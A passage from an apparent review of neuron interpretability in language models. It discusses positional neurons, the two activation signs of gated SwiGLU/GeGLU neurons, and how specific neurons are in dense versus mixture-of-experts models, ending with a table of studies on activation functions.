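There is also some evidence of what these neurons do. The output weights of the "weather" neuron raise the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lower the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes information about the current token once that information is no longer useful.

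*Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional* describes another kind of neuron that a quick inspection would almost certainly get wrong. Whether a "positional" neuron fires depends mainly on a token's position in the text, and in the clearest cases on nothing else. In the second layer of the smallest model studied, ten of these neurons are each active in a different set of position ranges, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. The texts that activate such a neuron most strongly would have no subject in common, and text snippets don't normally show token positions, so an evaluator would label the neuron uninterpretable even though a short list of position ranges describes it almost perfectly.

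ReLU alone doesn't explain all this structure. The OPT model with 350 million parameters also uses ReLU, but it has no dead neurons, and its neurons aren't tied to small sets of tokens in the same way. Voita and colleagues think this is because it applies LayerNorm after each block, while the other OPT models apply it before. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues also uses ReLU, and its typical neuron was active often and had no theme that the rater could find. So ReLU makes it easy to tell when a neuron is active, but doesn't ensure that the activity is rare or has a theme.

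### The two signs of a gated neuron

Write a gated neuron's two readings of the residual stream $x$ as $g = w_{gate} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{up} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large and positive, the sigmoid inside SiLU is close to 1, so $\sigma(g) \approx g$ and

$$a \approx g\,u$$

To see which inputs make this product large, suppose that the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Take an input of length $R$ in the plane of the two vectors, at an angle $\theta$ from $w_{gate}$. Then $g = R\cos\theta$ and $u = R\sin\theta$, so

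$$a \approx R^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta = \frac{R^2}{2}\sin 2\theta$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, in the direction $w_{gate} + w_{up}$, and most negative at −45 degrees, in the direction $w_{gate} - w_{up}$. These two directions are at right angles, so there is no reason to expect the texts that produce them to be similar.

With $w_{gate} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{up} = (0, 1)$, the input (3, 3) gives an activation of $2.86 \times 3 \approx 8.6$, and (3, −3) gives about −8.6. The coordinates of (−3, −3) also have a positive product, but SiLU shrinks the gate value from −3 to −0.14, so the activation is only about 0.4.

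Real neurons are close to this idealised case. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that the two input vectors of most neurons are nearly at right angles in the 12 models they examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the predicted directions on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B. For strong activations, the average direction a neuron was most sensitive to roughly matched the sum or the difference of its two vectors. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common.

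Suppose a neuron's ten strongest positive activations are all in recipes and its ten strongest negative ones are all in court rulings. An evaluator who ranks texts by absolute activation gets a mixture of the two. No rule covers more than half of the snippets, so the neuron fails the 80% test. The evaluator would find two simple themes by looking at each sign separately.

The way a study handles signs can therefore change its reported share a great deal. If each sign has a readable theme 60% of the time, and the two signs of a neuron are independent, then:

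- 60% of neurons pass if the study looks only at positive activations
- 36% pass if both signs need a theme
- 84% pass if one readable sign is enough
- almost none pass if the snippets are an even mixture of both signs and the themes differ

For these neurons, looking only at positive activations is arbitrary, though it is the easiest option. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{up}$ and the output vector turns the neuron's positive activations negative, and vice versa, but leaves its effect on the model unchanged. Two copies of a model that behave identically could therefore get different labels for the same neuron, depending on which signs training produced.

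Gerstner and Schütze also studied individual neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model that uses SwiGLU. One neuron in layer 30 promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative, which happens in contexts to do with time where the model isn't yet predicting "when". If the activation is positive, the neuron suppresses "when" further. Someone who inspected only positive activations would miss the contexts in which the neuron promotes "when".

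A neuron in layer 31 whose output concerns the word "again" is stranger. Its strong positive activations are often on punctuation before words like "meanwhile" or "instead", and its strong negative activations have no obvious connection to "again". But some of its weaker negative activations make sense, because they occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once", and the neuron makes "again" more likely there. The gate reading in these cases is slightly negative, so the effect depends on the small negative values of SiLU that researchers often treat as zero. For this neuron's negative activations, the usual advice to trust strong activations over weak ones would be wrong.

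In many of Gerstner and Schütze's case studies, one sign had much stronger activations than the other and was often easier to interpret. This seems at odds with the even balance that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma. However, Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons in the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable, and such neurons may be more lopsided than most.

Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a gated neuron as two units, but it isn't settled whether it should count as more. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing neurons, distinguishes all four combinations of the signs of $g$ and $u$ because they sometimes have quite different functions. Two units are probably enough for the strongest activations, which rarely have a negative gate. The "again" neuron is a reason to look at all four combinations when weaker activations matter.

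Gated neurons may be more selective than ungated ones. Gerstner and Schütze describe "double checking", in which a neuron's two input vectors test for the same concept in different ways. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Ignoring the small values from a negative gate, a neuron that used (1, 0) for both inputs would respond positively in half of the plane, while one that used (1, 0) and (0, 1) would do so in only a quarter. This could make a positive activation more specific, though nobody in these studies compared the readability of gated neurons with that of otherwise identical ungated ones.

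*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) shows what such a comparison could look like. It trains pairs of small models, with 9 and 30 million parameters, using either SwiGLU or a gate proportional to $\tanh(g)\,\text{sech}(g)$. That function peaks at about $g = 0.88$ and falls back towards zero, so the approximation $a \approx g\,u$ no longer holds for large $g$. In the models with the new gate, large values of $g$ contributed much less to the output. Suppressing large values of $g$ in trained SwiGLU models made performance worse, so those models rely on the range where the two signs separate cleanly. The experiment didn't measure whether either design gave more readable neurons.

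### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Models with the same activation function can differ a lot in how specific their neurons are. The clearest example comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with 1,500 two-word phrases, or bigrams.

They chose phrases, such as "social security", whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict. For each phrase they collected 1,600 texts that contain it, 800 that contain only the first word and 800 that contain only the second, so a unit that responds to "security" in general can't separate texts with the phrase from texts without it well. They picked the unit in the first six layers that best recognised the phrase, then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase.

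| Model | Units | Strongest text contains the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of an ordinary transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of a transcoder trained at many sizes at once | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Neurons | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

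Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B are dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron of a layer. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 experts of 704 neurons, and every token passes through eight of them plus a shared expert of 2,112 neurons. The 0.9% figure presumably refers to this shared expert.

Both Gemma models use GeGLU, so the activation function can't explain the rise from 0% to 20.1%. The number of neurons might explain it. The routed experts contain about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B, so the search has almost nine times as many candidates, and the model has more room to give a rare phrase its own neuron. The router probably helps too, because a neuron can respond only to tokens that reach its expert, which is about one in 16 if the router spreads tokens evenly. If a neuron would otherwise respond to two unrelated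 themes, the router may send the tokens for one of them to another expert.

The two models also differ in size, generation and training data, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result preliminary. A stronger test would compare a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of neurons and the same training text.

The test is also narrow. A neuron that fires on all text about music would fail it for every phrase and still be easy to interpret, so 0% doesn't mean dense neurons can't be interpreted. The test covers only early layers, where transcoder features are least likely to match single neurons. The 75.6% also isn't typical of transcoders. The two transcoders for Qwen recognised the phrases about equally well, but one matched eight times as often as the other, and Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute most of that gap to how they trained the two transcoders.

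### Which comparisons isolate the activation function

The comparisons in this table differ in what they hold fixed. Only one uses blinded labels and changes only the activation function. It compares the 16-layer SoLU model with a control of the same depth that also has the extra LayerNorm, but it is too small to show how much of the benefit comes from SoLU itself. There is good evidence that SoLU and the extra LayerNorm together make strong activations easier to read. These studies don't support any ranking of ReLU, GeLU and gated neurons by readability.

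| Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result | Did only the activation function differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary models and SoLU models with LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | Blinded quick labels | About 35% and 60% interpretable, up to 40 layers | No, the SoLU models also had an extra LayerNorm |
| LayerNorm-only control and SoLU with LayerNorm, 16 layers (Elhage and colleagues) | Blinded quick labels | Control about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU rates | **Yes** |
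| Ordinary models and SoLU without LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | Informal impression | SoLU neurons seemed much more interpretable | **Yes**, but the SoLU models also predicted text less well |
| OPT-350M and the other OPT models (Voita and colleagues) | Dead neurons and neurons tied to a few tokens | No dead neurons in OPT-350M, many in the largest models | No, all use ReLU |
| Gated models and the older GPT-2 and OPT (Gerstner and Schütze) | Where neurons remove what they detect | Mostly later layers in gated models, earlier layers in older ones | No, the models differ in many ways |
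| SwiGLU and a gate that falls back to zero (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*) | Contribution of large gate values | Much smaller with the new gate | **Yes**, but without a measure of readability |
| Gemma 3 4B and routed experts in Gemma 4 (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Bigram test | 0.0% and 20.1% | No, both use GeGLU |
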